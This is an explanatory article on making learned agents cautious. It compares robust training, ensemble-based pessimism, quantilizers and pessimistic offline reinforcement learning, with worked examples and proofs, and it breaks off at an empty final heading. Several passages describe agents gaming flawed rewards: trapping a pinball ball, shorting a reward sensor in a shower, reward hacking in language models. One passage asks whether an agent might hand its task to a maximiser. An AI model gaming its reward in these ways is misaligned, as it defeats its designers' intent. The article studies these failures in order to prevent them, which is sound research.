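# Pessimism added at deployment versus robustness built in during training

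## Where caution can enter a learned agent

A learned agent is a program that gets its behaviour from training instead of hand-written rules. It may steer a car, move a robot arm or pick which of several drafts a chatbot sends. Its designers cannot train it on everything it will meet, so they use two broad approaches to make it careful where its experience runs out. Robust training exposes the agent to hard, varied or hostile conditions while it is still learning, in the hope that the finished agent copes by itself. Pessimism scores each option by a low estimate of its worth, lower where the agent knows less, which steers the agent away from gambles. People commonly think of robustness as built in during training and pessimism as added at deployment, when the agent goes into use. Safety depends on which of them still works when conditions change in a way nobody planned for.

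*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that meets snow for the first time. Snow makes the road both more dangerous and different in appearance, so the car's experience is least reliable when mistakes are most harmful. A sensible driver would slow down, but current learning algorithms do not develop that habit on their own.

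### Policies, rewards and unfamiliar situations

Most of the methods come from reinforcement learning, which treats behaviour as a loop. At each step the environment is in some state. The agent receives an observation of that state and takes an action, and the environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses actions from what it observes. Training adjusts the policy so that it earns a high return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

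$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

The value of a state is the average return the policy earns starting from that state. The value of an action, often written $Q(s,a)$, is the average return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. When designers can't write the reward as a formula, they train a reward model, a learned scorer that stands in for the true goal. The dynamics are the rule for how one state leads to the next, such as how far a car slides when it brakes.

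Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it meets in use. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) separates five sources of shift: the starting state, how states produce observations, how the hardware and software carry out the policy, the dynamics, and the reward. For example, a robot may start in a new room, look through a scratched lens, run on a chip that rounds its numbers, carry a heavier load, or be rewarded for different things. A shift is unanticipated when neither the training conditions nor the designer's list of perturbations included it.

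An agent can be uncertain because an outcome depends on chance or because it lacks knowledge. No amount of study will reveal which number a fair die will show next, but a few hundred rolls would show whether an unfamiliar die is loaded. Uncertainty from lack of knowledge is called epistemic uncertainty, and it is the kind that matters in unfamiliar situations. A method that guards only against chance does nothing in a task where every picture has one correct label, because the task involves no chance.

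Designers usually measure epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble, which is a set of models trained on the same task from different random starting points. Training makes the models agree on familiar inputs, but they can differ on unfamiliar ones, so designers use the size of the disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.

### What counts as cautious

An agent is cautious here if it takes a low-risk option, stops or asks for help in unfamiliar situations, and loses little performance in familiar ones. The second condition rules out an agent that always asks for help, which would be useless. Mohammedalamen and colleagues describe the first condition in similar terms. Their cautious agent seeks oversight when it is available, prefers the more certain of two similarly promising actions, and prefers situations where mistakes do little harm.

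*Learning When Not to Learn* gives a formal model of stopping, in which an agent in each round either abstains, for a guaranteed reward of 0, or commits to a policy it already has. The reward for committing is bounded above but not below, so abstaining can be better even when committing usually earns a positive reward. Under stated conditions, the proposed algorithm's average shortfall against the best choices shrinks towards zero. One condition is that inputs are drawn independently from a single fixed distribution, so the result covers an agent learning which of its ordinary inputs to avoid, but not an agent that meets a new kind of input.

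### A boot among the digits

A small labelling task, which Mohammedalamen and colleagues also ran as a full experiment, illustrates the idea. An agent sees a picture of a handwritten digit and chooses one of eleven actions. Ten of them name a digit, with a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The eleventh asks for help and always earns 0.25, so naming a digit is worthwhile whenever the agent has a better than one-in-four chance of being right. The agent trains only on digits, and is then shown a picture of a boot.

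Suppose the agent has three reward models, each trained separately on the same digits. For the answer "7" they predict rewards of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.05, and each predicts a lower reward for the other nine digits. All three predict 0.25 for asking for help. An agent that chooses the action with the highest mean prediction answers "7", which has a mean of 0.35, but one that uses the minimum prediction asks for help, because the minimum for "7" is only 0.05.

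Milder forms of pessimism give the same result. The average of the two lowest scores is 0.075, and the mean minus half the standard deviation, a common kind of lower bound, is about 0.16. But when the same agent sees a clear 7, the models predict 0.98, 0.97 and 0.99. The minimum is 0.97, so the agent answers, as it would without pessimism.

Whether an agent with a single model asks for help would depend on luck. With ten wrong answers available, it will pass over the help action if it rates just one of them too highly.

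The example also relies on the three models giving help the same score. In the first version of the paper, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) explain why an ordinary ensemble can learn to do this. Training tends to favour small weights. When an action's reward never varies, the weights that tie its score to the picture shrink towards zero, leaving a constant that every model predicts for any picture. In a footnote, they also warn against equating caution with robustness to epistemic uncertainty, because whether a worst-case rule produces cautious behaviour depends on what the ensemble is uncertain about. In the example, the same rule would have chosen "7" if the models' scores had differed for help and matched for "7".

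Nobody told the agent to look out for boots, but the change in the picture produced disagreement about reward. The main attraction of pessimism for unanticipated shifts is that a designer need not list the possible surprises in advance.

### Four moments

Caution can enter earliest through the training conditions. Domain randomisation varies the physics or the imagery of a simulator during training, and the policy learns to do well across the variations. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this still optimises for the average case. Robust training in the strict sense goes after the worst case. The designer states a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible environments, the uncertainty set, and training looks for the policy $\pi$ that does best in whichever member of the set is worst for it:

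$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ J(\pi, P),$$

where $J(\pi,P)$ is the expected return of the policy in environment $P$. In adversarial training an opponent or a search procedure hunts for that worst member. The same idea carries over to large general-purpose models. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a plan from Google DeepMind, describe robust training as expanding the range of inputs a system trains on, with the focus on inputs that cause failures.

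Caution can also enter through values learned from fixed data. Offline reinforcement learning takes a record of past behaviour and learns a policy from it without trying anything new. An agent that can experiment gains from optimism, because overrating an untested action leads it to test the action and find out. An offline agent never finds out. It ends up choosing, with confidence, actions that the record barely covers. The remedy in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is to subtract a penalty:

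$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \hat{r}(s,a) + \hat{P}\hat{V}(s,a) - \Gamma(s,a).$$

The first two terms are the estimated immediate reward and the estimated value of what follows. The penalty $\Gamma$ grows with the uncertainty of the estimate. In a simple version, the penalty is $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times that action appears in the record for that state and $\alpha$ is a constant the designer chooses. With $\alpha = 1$, the penalty is 0.1 for an action with a hundred recorded tries and 0.5 for one with four.

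That choice of $\alpha$ is normally permanent. Hong, Kumar and Levine (2022), in *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that an agent built this way cannot correct itself in use, even when its observations show that it is far too pessimistic. Their alternative moves part of the decision to deployment. Training produces a family of values $Q(s,a,\delta)$, each the highest lower bound on the true value that should hold with probability at least $1-\delta$. The agent is more cautious when $\delta$ is small, and it adjusts $\delta$ in use according to what it observes. Some evidence suggests that the right setting is hard to know beforehand. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares optimistic and pessimistic policies on simulated running and hopping robots, and the preferred balance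 depended on the task that came after offline training.

The last place caution can enter is a calculation made at each decision, such as taking the minimum over three reward models or using a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution of actions. Herremans and colleagues start with an ordinarily trained agent and leave its networks unchanged. At every step, their method simulates a short way ahead and shifts each predicted state, within a set radius, towards whatever the agent values least. It then picks the action that does best under these shifts. The designer can choose the radius after training has finished.

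Even this method gets its model of the world and its values from training. It also needs an ensemble of models so that it can stop a simulation where they disagree. In a test on a simulated robot arm, the "robust" agent without this cut-off did worse than the agent it was meant to improve.

| Family of methods | When caution enters | What the designer expects to go badly |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | Training conditions | Dynamics or observations |
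| Worst-case and adversarial training | Training conditions | Dynamics, actions or observations |
| Pessimistic offline reinforcement learning | Values learned from fixed data | Reward and dynamics, where the record is thin |
| Confidence-conditioned values | Learned in training, setting chosen at deployment | Reward and dynamics, where the record is thin |
| Worst-case planning with a trained agent | Each decision | Dynamics |
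| Lowest score from several reward models | Each decision | Reward |
| Quantilizers | Each decision | Reward |

Conservative value estimation, the best-known form of pessimism in reinforcement learning, usually happens in training. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls conservatism the field's dominant design principle and describes what classical methods produce as a static, final decision rule. The common contrast between pessimism at deployment and robustness in training leaves out this kind of pessimism, which is applied during training.

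Pessimism and robust training also overlap mathematically. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, note that conservative methods commonly maximise return under the worst model consistent with the data. Robust training uses the same max-min formula, but its uncertainty set comes from what the designer anticipates rather than from gaps in the data. How an agent guards against the worst case is therefore a separate question from when it does so.

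Ni and colleagues illustrate why the timing matters with a choice between two slot machines. The first pays out half the time, and the training data contains only plays of that machine. Members of an ensemble trained on this data disagree roughly ten times as much about the second machine as about the first. If the penalty for disagreement is large enough, the agent always plays the first machine, regardless of what the second would pay. An agent trained without the penalty, to do well on average across the plausible machines, briefly tries the second machine after deployment and then commits to whichever is better. Compared with the penalized agent, it earns slightly less when the second machine is worse and clearly more when it is better.

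By the criterion above, the penalised agent is the cautious one, and its caution has a drawback. But its choice was fixed during training. When a policy frozen after pessimistic training meets a state unlike any in its training data, it runs no new check and follows whatever its network extrapolates. The penalty steered it away from actions that were poorly covered in the data, but doesn't enable it to detect that its environment has changed.

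### What each approach needs

Robust training needs a set of conditions to prepare for. A policy trained to handle heavier loads and slippery floors won't necessarily slow down when its lens is scratched. Experiments support this. Across published benchmarks and their own small grid-world tests, Wibowo and colleagues found that the ranking of methods depended on which part of the problem shifted, and no method came first under every shift. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark of more than 60 tasks that disrupts observations, actions, rewards and dynamics, also exposed weaknesses in current algorithms. A designer can add more conditions to training, but someone still has to think of them.

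Pessimism needs an uncertainty estimate that rises when predictions become less reliable, and ensembles do not always supply one. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) trained ensembles of five networks to estimate traffic speeds across a road system from measurements at some points. The ensemble's uncertainty stayed uniformly low away from the measured points and sometimes jumped at them. Its probability forecasts scored worse than a constant guess fitted to the training speeds. This was the worst result among eight datasets, and Vieira and colleagues' proposed explanation concerns how graph networks average over neighbours, so the problem may not occur in other designs.

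Larger models and more data can also weaken caution based on ensemble disagreement. Using digits and clothing, the same pairing as in the boot example, Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that disagreement shrank as networks grew wider, while accuracy held steady and disagreement separated clothing from digits slightly better. That is enough to flag the strangest pictures in a batch, but it may not be enough for an agent that subtracts a fixed multiple of the disagreement and compares the result with a sure 0.25, because that rule depends on the size of the disagreement. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) adds that epistemic uncertainty becomes less useful for spotting unfamiliar inputs as a model sees more familiar ones. *Position* (2026) argues that the number of models in an ensemble caps how much they can disagree, and that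 disagreement cannot reliably separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs even under a large shift.

These results concern predictive networks, and an agent needs only enough disagreement to change its choice. Still, *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that ensemble disagreement involves no explicit comparison with the training inputs. Models that have converged on similar solutions can make the same mistake. If the three reward models had scored "7" at 0.9, 0.88 and 0.91 for the boot, the minimum would have been 0.88, and the pessimistic agent would have answered without asking.

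## What can be proved about quantilizers

An ensemble cannot detect a mistake that all its members share, as when all three reward models scored "7" near 0.9 for the boot. A quantilizer limits the harm from such a mistake without having to detect it or estimate how uncertain a score is. It does this by limiting how far the agent can depart from a trusted pattern of behaviour to get a higher score.

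Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers in 2015 as an alternative to agents that always take the highest-scoring action. Such agents can go wrong because the score may leave out something important. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

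### The rule and its cap

A quantilizer needs a base distribution $D$, a score $U$ and a fraction $q$. The base distribution gives each action a probability, for example the probability that a person would take it. The agent ranks the actions by score and keeps the best ones until their base probabilities add up to $q$. It then picks among these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities:

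$$Q_q(a) = \begin{cases} D(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ scores above the cut-off} \\ \text{whatever probability is left} & \text{if } a \text{ is at the cut-off} \\ 0 & \text{if } a \text{ scores below it.} \end{cases}$$

When $q = 1$, the agent simply imitates the base. As $q$ shrinks towards zero, the agent gets closer to always choosing the highest-scoring action among those the base might take. The designer can set $q$ after training, and the agent applies the caution at each decision, but the base and the score usually come from training.

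Suppose four actions have base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and scores of 1, 2, 3 and 10. A maximiser always takes the fourth. With $q = 0.1$, the fourth action fills half of the top tenth and the third fills the rest, so the quantilizer takes each of them half the time. The fourth action's probability rises from 5% to 50%. This tenfold increase is the largest possible for this $q$, because a quantilizer never makes an action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

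Let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the hidden loss of an action, meaning the amount by which its score overstates its true value. The cap on probabilities then gives a cap on the average hidden loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[c] = \sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c].$$

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected hidden loss of its base, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. If the base's expected hidden loss is at most $k$, the quantilizer's expected true value is at least $\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[U] - k/q$.

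Reducing $q$ raises both the first term and the amount subtracted from it. Suppose the base's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the top fraction $q$ has an average score of $1 - q/2$, and suppose $k = 0.001$. Imitation guarantees about 0.5. A quantilizer with $q = 0.045$ guarantees about 0.96, which is close to the best possible, but with $q = 0.001$ the guarantee falls to about zero. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, compares choosing $q$ to turning a knob. Performance seems to improve as the risk increases, until the agent fails, possibly without warning. The designer would need to know $k$ to stop in time, and the overview asks how anyone would estimate it.

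### Why no other rule guarantees more

Take any other rule $S$ for choosing actions, and find the action $a^*$ whose probability it raises most relative to the base. Call that factor $t = S(a^*)/D(a^*)$. Now suppose that all the hidden loss sits on this one action, in the amount $k/D(a^*)$. The base's average hidden loss is still $k$, as the designer assumed, but the average under $S$ is

$$S(a^*) \cdot \frac{k}{D(a^*)} = t\,k.$$

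If a single action can be arbitrarily bad, nothing rules this case out. The worst-case hidden loss of a rule therefore depends only on $t$, the largest factor by which it multiplies any action's base probability. For a given $t$, a designer gets the highest average score by raising the best-scoring action to $t$ times its base probability, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. This rule is a quantilizer with $q = 1/t$. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, credits both the guarantee and its optimality to Taylor. The best $q$ still depends on the scores and on $k$. If the scores hardly differ, it may be 1, which means imitation.

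A more familiar way to keep an agent close to its demonstrations is to maximise a weighted sum of reward and imitation, such as $U(a) + \lambda \log D(a)$. Carey points out that such a rule settles on a single action, which may be very rare under the base. With $\lambda = 1$, an action with a score of 5 and a base probability of 1 in 100 gets a total of about 0.4. An action with a score of 20 and a base probability of one in a million gets about 6.2, so the agent takes it every time, a million times as often as the base would. A 0.01-quantilizer would take it at most once in 10,000 decisions. A larger $\lambda$ would reverse this choice, but a high enough score can outweigh any fixed $\lambda$. When actions vary continuously, each exact action has a base probability of zero, and the ratio of the agent's probability to the base's has no limit.

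Some training methods penalise the agent's average divergence from the base distribution $D$, which spreads its choices by making each action's probability proportional to $D(a)\,e^{U(a)/\lambda}$. This is milder than picking a single action, but the factor $e^{U(a)/\lambda}$ grows exponentially with the score $U(a)$, so the cap on this factor depends on the limit on the scores.

### One decision and many

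Suppose an action that would be a disaster has a base probability of 1 in 10,000. With $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer takes it in at most 1% of decisions. If the agent makes 100 independent decisions at that limit, the chance of at least one disaster is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

Imitating the base 100 times carries a risk of about 1%. To keep the quantilizer's total risk below 10%, the designer would have to raise $q$ to almost 0.1. To keep it near 1%, $q$ would have to be almost 1, which leaves no room for improving on the base.

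Some harms come from combinations of actions that are harmless one at a time. If a trading agent's base buys or sells a small lot each minute with equal probability, and the score favours selling, a 0.5-quantilizer that decides minute by minute will sell every time. Each choice is only twice as likely as under the base, yet a run of twenty sales, which the base produces about once in a million tries, becomes certain. An agent that quantilized whole twenty-minute plans with the same $q$ would at most double the chance of that run, but it would need a trusted distribution over plans and would gain much less from using its score. MIRI lists poor behaviour in repeated games among the main weaknesses of ordinary quantilizers. A partial remedy exists when the dynamics are known and hidden penalties attach to single states. An algorithm can then compute a quantilizing policy for the whole sequence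 in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

### When hidden effects can also be good

So far the score could only overstate an action's value, but Carey also allows it to understate the value. True performance is the sum of the explicit reward $U$ and a hidden reward $I$, and the demonstrations are adequate if their average hidden reward is at least $-k$. The assumption is that a teacher may forget to mention something but will mostly do it properly when showing the task. The rule with the best guarantee depends on how good or bad the hidden reward of a single action can be.

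| Hidden reward of a single action | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average performance |
|---|---|---|
| At most $c$, with no lower limit | A quantilizer | $\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[U] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,c$ |
| At least $-c$, with no upper limit | Optimising or imitating, whichever guarantees more | The larger of $\max U - c$ and $\mathbb{E}_D[U] - k$ |
| No limit in either direction | Imitating | $\mathbb{E}_D[U] - k$ |

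In the first case, the guarantee is weaker if demonstrations can have hidden benefits, because benefits in some can mask larger losses in others. With $q = 0.1$ and $k = 1$, the quantilizer's guarantee is its average score minus 10 if $c = 0$, and minus 19 if $c = 1$.

In the second case the worst loss is known, so there is little point in spreading out the risk. If the demonstrations score 5 on average and $k = 1$, imitation guarantees 4. If the best action scores 20 and no hidden loss exceeds 10, optimising guarantees 10. If hidden losses can reach 18, optimising guarantees only 2 and imitation is better. Carey's proof shows that no rule can guarantee more than the larger of the two amounts. Carey states the theorem as saying that no rule can guarantee more than either amount, which is too strong because optimising and imitating each attain their own guarantee and the two usually differ.

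Quantilizers do worst in the third case. An agent that departs from the base distribution must take some action more often and another less often. The first might hide an enormous loss and the second an equally large benefit, which cancel out in the demonstrations but not in the agent's behaviour. MIRI's summary has a related warning about settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. A quantilizer is therefore best suited to tasks where the designer has written down the benefits but might have missed some harms.

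### Three tests of the theory

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately flawed score. In Mountain Car, the agent should drive a car out of a valley and reach the finish quickly, but the score rewards being further to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should stay up and move forward, but the score rewards leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the score is the game's own, but the designer does not want the agent to collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

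Unlike the rule above, the quantilizers in these tests apply their caution before training. Carey ranked recordings of human play by their flawed scores, kept the top fraction $q$, and trained a network to imitate those recordings. The finished network made no further check.

| Task | Recordings | What the optimiser did | Quantilizer against imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill | Somewhat worse |
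| Hopper | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over | Clearly better with $q = 0.01$, otherwise little different |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Trapped the ball | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers achieved better true performance than the optimisers in all three tasks. Carey also writes in the abstract that quantilization outperformed the baselines, but it clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper. The theory had not predicted that pattern. The quantilizer has a guarantee only in Video Pinball, because that is the only one of the three tasks where hidden reward has an upper limit.

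Carey mentions that theory and practice may differ because the agents had only samples from the base distribution, and because the networks only approximated the selected behaviour. The number of recordings probably matters too. The top 1% is about 38 recordings in Hopper but only about 4 in Video Pinball, which is very little for a network that learns from screen images. All three tests used the same environment for the recordings and the evaluation, so they don't show how quantilizers perform under distribution shift.

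### Corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied a related problem in which the agent sees false rewards in some states. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. They proved that no agent can do well in general without assumptions about where corruption can occur, because the robot can't tell whether the shower reading is false or all the others are.

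They then made the problem much easier by assuming that at most $m$ of the $n$ states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are plentiful, meaning at most a fraction $\delta$ of the states have a true reward below $\delta$. Regret is the true reward an agent loses per step compared with an agent that knows the environment. Even under these assumptions, regret can be nearly the worst possible, both for an agent that maximises the observed reward and for one that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one.

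Their quantilizing agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, and stays there. At least $(1-\delta)n$ states qualify, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most $m/((1-\delta)n)$. Otherwise the agent earns at least $\delta$ per step. The best choice is $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{m/n}$, which limits the regret to

$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{m/n}\right)^2.$$

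If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the quantilizer's regret is at most about 0.06, compared with nearly 1 for the other two agents. Randomness alone isn't enough, because an agent that usually takes the best-looking action and sometimes a random one does badly when most actions lead to the corrupt state. The quantilizer samples states rather than actions, so it doesn't matter how many actions lead to the corrupt one.

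Everitt and colleagues also ran an experiment on a small grid with one, two or four good tiles worth 0.9 and one corrupt tile, which displayed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. With four good tiles, an ordinary learning agent earned an average true reward of 0.009, while a quantilizer with $\delta = 0.8$, the value given by the formula, earned 0.77. With only one good tile, the formula's value worked poorly because good tiles were no longer plentiful. The same quantilizer earned 0.05, while a less selective one with $\delta = 0.2$ earned 0.38.

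These proofs assume that the rewards and the pattern of corruption stay fixed, and that the agent has visited every state before it chooses. Everitt and colleagues also extended the method to tasks where the agent can't stay in one place, but describe that version as unsuitable for practical use.

### In a new situation

The proof of the $1/q$ cap does not assume that the score is accurate. The cap would therefore hold even if snow or a scratched lens made the score meaningless, or if every model in an ensemble made the same mistake. This is a considerable advantage over methods that rely on an uncertainty estimate when the shift is unanticipated.

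The cap relies on the base being safe in the new situation. In the earlier example, with evenly spread scores and $q = 0.045$, the guarantee falls from 0.96 to about −1.24 if a change in conditions raises the base's average hidden loss from 0.001 to 0.1. A quantilizer with $q = 0.45$ would still guarantee 0.55, but the rule includes no measure of how unfamiliar the situation is, so the agent has no reason to switch.

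Whether the base distribution stays safe depends on where it comes from. Human drivers would slow down in snow, but a network trained on recordings from dry roads may keep proposing dry-road speeds, and the quantilizer can only choose from what the network proposes. If the network gives crawling a probability of 1 in 10,000, a 0.01-quantilizer will crawl at most 1% of the time, even if the score ranks crawling first.

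A quantilizer can also discard caution that the base had. In the boot example, a base that picks each of the eleven actions equally often asks for help one time in eleven. With $q = 1/11$ and the mean of the three reward models' first set of predictions as its score, the quantilizer always answers "7". Ranking the actions by their minimum prediction instead puts the help action first. The two kinds of caution can therefore work together, with a pessimistic score to choose among actions and the cap to limit the harm when that score is wrong.

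Language models are a natural place to try quantilizing because a model can serve as a base that is easy to sample from. Recent work has mostly studied related methods, especially best-of-N, which picks any given answer at most $N$ times as often as the model would. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses methods that draw several answers and select among them by a learned score. It defines reward hacking as the point beyond which stronger selection raises the learned score but lowers the true reward. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference entry on a discussion site, still describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

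### Objections

The most practical objection is that the cap that limits rare disasters also limits rare successes. If a person would think of a brilliant plan once in a million tries, a 0.01-quantilizer will choose it at most once in 10,000. The size of the performance loss in practice is unknown. Shah and colleagues point out that most methods of this family remain untested in frontier systems. The exception they name is training that rewards an agent for steps an overseer approves of, instead of for eventual results. They think experiments are needed to determine how much performance the other methods sacrifice for safety and whether they can be made competitive. The loss matters less for tasks where doing somewhat better than a skilled person is enough.

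Critics have also argued that a quantilizer is no safer than a perfect optimiser that can output only a few bits of information. In a long, fixed list of plans drawn at random from the base, about one in 1,024 belongs to the top 1/1,024, so an optimiser can identify such a plan by its position in the list, which takes about ten bits. By this argument, quantilizing has the same weaknesses as controlling a powerful system by restricting its output.

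The equivalence holds for the score but not for the hidden loss. With a fixed list, the optimiser picks the same plan every time, and that plan may carry all of the hidden loss. The quantilizer's random draw prevents this. The argument in the other direction, that a quantilizer can match any optimiser with a short output, also assumes a base that gives simple programs a substantial probability, which a base built from human behaviour may not do.

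A quantilizer might also hand its task to a maximiser, since that would be an effective way to get a high score. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid doing so if such delegation is very unlikely under its base distribution. If the base probability of delegating is one in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer delegates with probability at most one in 10,000. This reply is weaker if the base distribution comes from people who hand work to software agents every day. *Embedded Agency* raises the same difficulty for agents that improve themselves or build successors, since a quantilizer has no special reason to make the new agent a quantilizer too.

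## What can be proved about lower bounds on learned values

A quantilizer limits how far an agent can depart from trusted behaviour, however wrong its scores are. Pessimistic offline reinforcement learning instead tries to correct the scores by replacing each learned value with a lower bound, usually while the agent learns from recorded data.

### Why untried actions look good

Suppose a record covers ten actions. One has an average reward of 1 and appears 100 times, while the other nine have an average reward of 0 and appear once each. Rewards for each action have a standard deviation of 1. The estimate for the good action will be close to 1, but the estimate for each of the others is a single noisy reward, and the highest of those nine is usually above 1. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will therefore choose a worthless one almost four times in five.

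Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, use a similar example to separate the estimates from the choice between them. Each estimate is right on average, but choosing the highest one favors estimates that happen to be too high, and the least-tried actions have the largest errors.

Tasks with many steps make this worse. Q-learning, a standard method, repeatedly moves the value of an action towards a target:

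$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is the recorded reward and $s'$ is the state that followed. An overestimate in the maximum passes into the value of the action before it, and from there to earlier actions. If every maximum is too high by 0.1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, repeated updates push the values up by almost 10. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an offline agent cannot correct such errors by trying the actions.

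### Subtracting a penalty

Jin and colleagues' remedy is pessimistic value iteration. It applies to tasks with a fixed number of steps $H$ and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step $h$ it does the following for every state:

1. It scores each action by the penalised estimate described earlier, the expected return minus a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ for uncertainty.
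2. It clips the result to between 0 and the most that the remaining steps could pay.
3. It picks the action with the highest result and uses that result as the value of the state.

The penalty has to be large enough. With probability at least $1-\xi$, it must exceed the estimation error for every state, action and step at once. When it does, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of the best policy $\pi^*$ by at most

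$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; 2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

The average on the right covers only the states and actions that the best policy would visit, so penalties on other actions do not affect it, however little data the record contains about them.

The proof is short when there is only one step. Let $\mu(a)$ be the true average reward of an action, $\hat\mu(a)$ its estimate, $a^*$ the best action and $\hat a$ the one with the highest penalised estimate. Then

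$$\mu(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat\mu(\hat a) - \Gamma(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat\mu(a^*) - \Gamma(a^*) \;\ge\; \mu(a^*) - 2\Gamma(a^*).$$

The first and last inequalities hold because the penalty exceeds the error, and the middle one holds because the agent chose $\hat a$ over $a^*$. The same argument works with any other action in place of $a^*$, so the agent also does nearly as well as any alternative that the record covers well.

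In the ten-action example, a penalty of $3/\sqrt{n}$ is 0.3 for the good action and 3 for each of the others. There is about a 97% chance that every penalty exceeds the corresponding error, in which case the agent gives up at most 0.6. The agent usually does much better than this bound, because it picks a worthless action only about one time in a thousand.

Counting tries is impossible when states rarely repeat. For that case Jin and colleagues describe each state and action by a list of $d$ features $\phi$ and assume that rewards and dynamics are linear in them. The penalty becomes

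$$\Gamma_h(s,a) = \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top \Lambda_h^{-1} \phi(s,a)},$$

where the matrix $\Lambda_h$ adds up the features in the record and $\beta$ sets the scale. The penalty is large for combinations of features that the record rarely contains. If $K$ recorded runs cover the best policy well, the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so four times as many runs halve it. Jin and colleagues also prove that no other method can do better in the worst case, apart from factors that depend on $d$ and $H$.

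### Coverage

The usual measure of coverage compares how often the best policy visits each state and action with how often the record does:

$$C^* = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{d_h^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{d_h^{\text{data}}(s,a)}.$$

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives an example in which a firm decides when to replace an engine. Replacing a high-mileage engine accounts for 31% of all decisions under the best policy, with earlier decisions weighted more heavily, and 4.2% under the firm's past policy, a ratio of about 7. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) gives a bound for a version of pessimistic value iteration that counts tries. The bound grows with $\sqrt{C^*/n}$, where $C^*$ is this ratio and $n$ is the number of recorded runs. The firm therefore needs about seven times as much data to get the same bound as it would with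 data recorded under the best policy.

If the best policy takes an action that never appears in the data, $C^*$ is infinite and the bound is vacuous. No algorithm can fix this, because the same data could come from an environment where the missing action is excellent or from one where it is ruinous.

The learned policy is therefore guaranteed to perform nearly as well as the best policy the data covers, but only if the environment's dynamics have not changed since the data was collected. Jin and colleagues allow the recorded actions to come from any source, even an adversary, but the recorded rewards and dynamics must match those of the task the agent will face.

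A car's record might contain 10,000 instances of braking on dry roads, which makes the penalty $3/\sqrt{n}$ for braking only 0.03. If the road ices over and the car's inputs look the same, the estimated value of braking is badly wrong, but the penalty stays tiny because it depends only on the number of recorded instances. Pessimism of this kind protects an agent where it has little data, but a change in dynamics can cause harm even for actions it has recorded many times.

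If a change alters the value of every policy by at most $\Delta$, the learned policy's shortfall grows by at most $2\Delta$. But a designer who did not foresee the change cannot know $\Delta$.

Collecting data from several environments doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that when the pooled data isn't labelled by environment, pessimistic value iteration converges to the best policy for the average environment. If half the runs come from dry roads and half from icy ones, the policy learns to drive as if the road had medium grip, which may suit neither.

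### Conservative Q-learning

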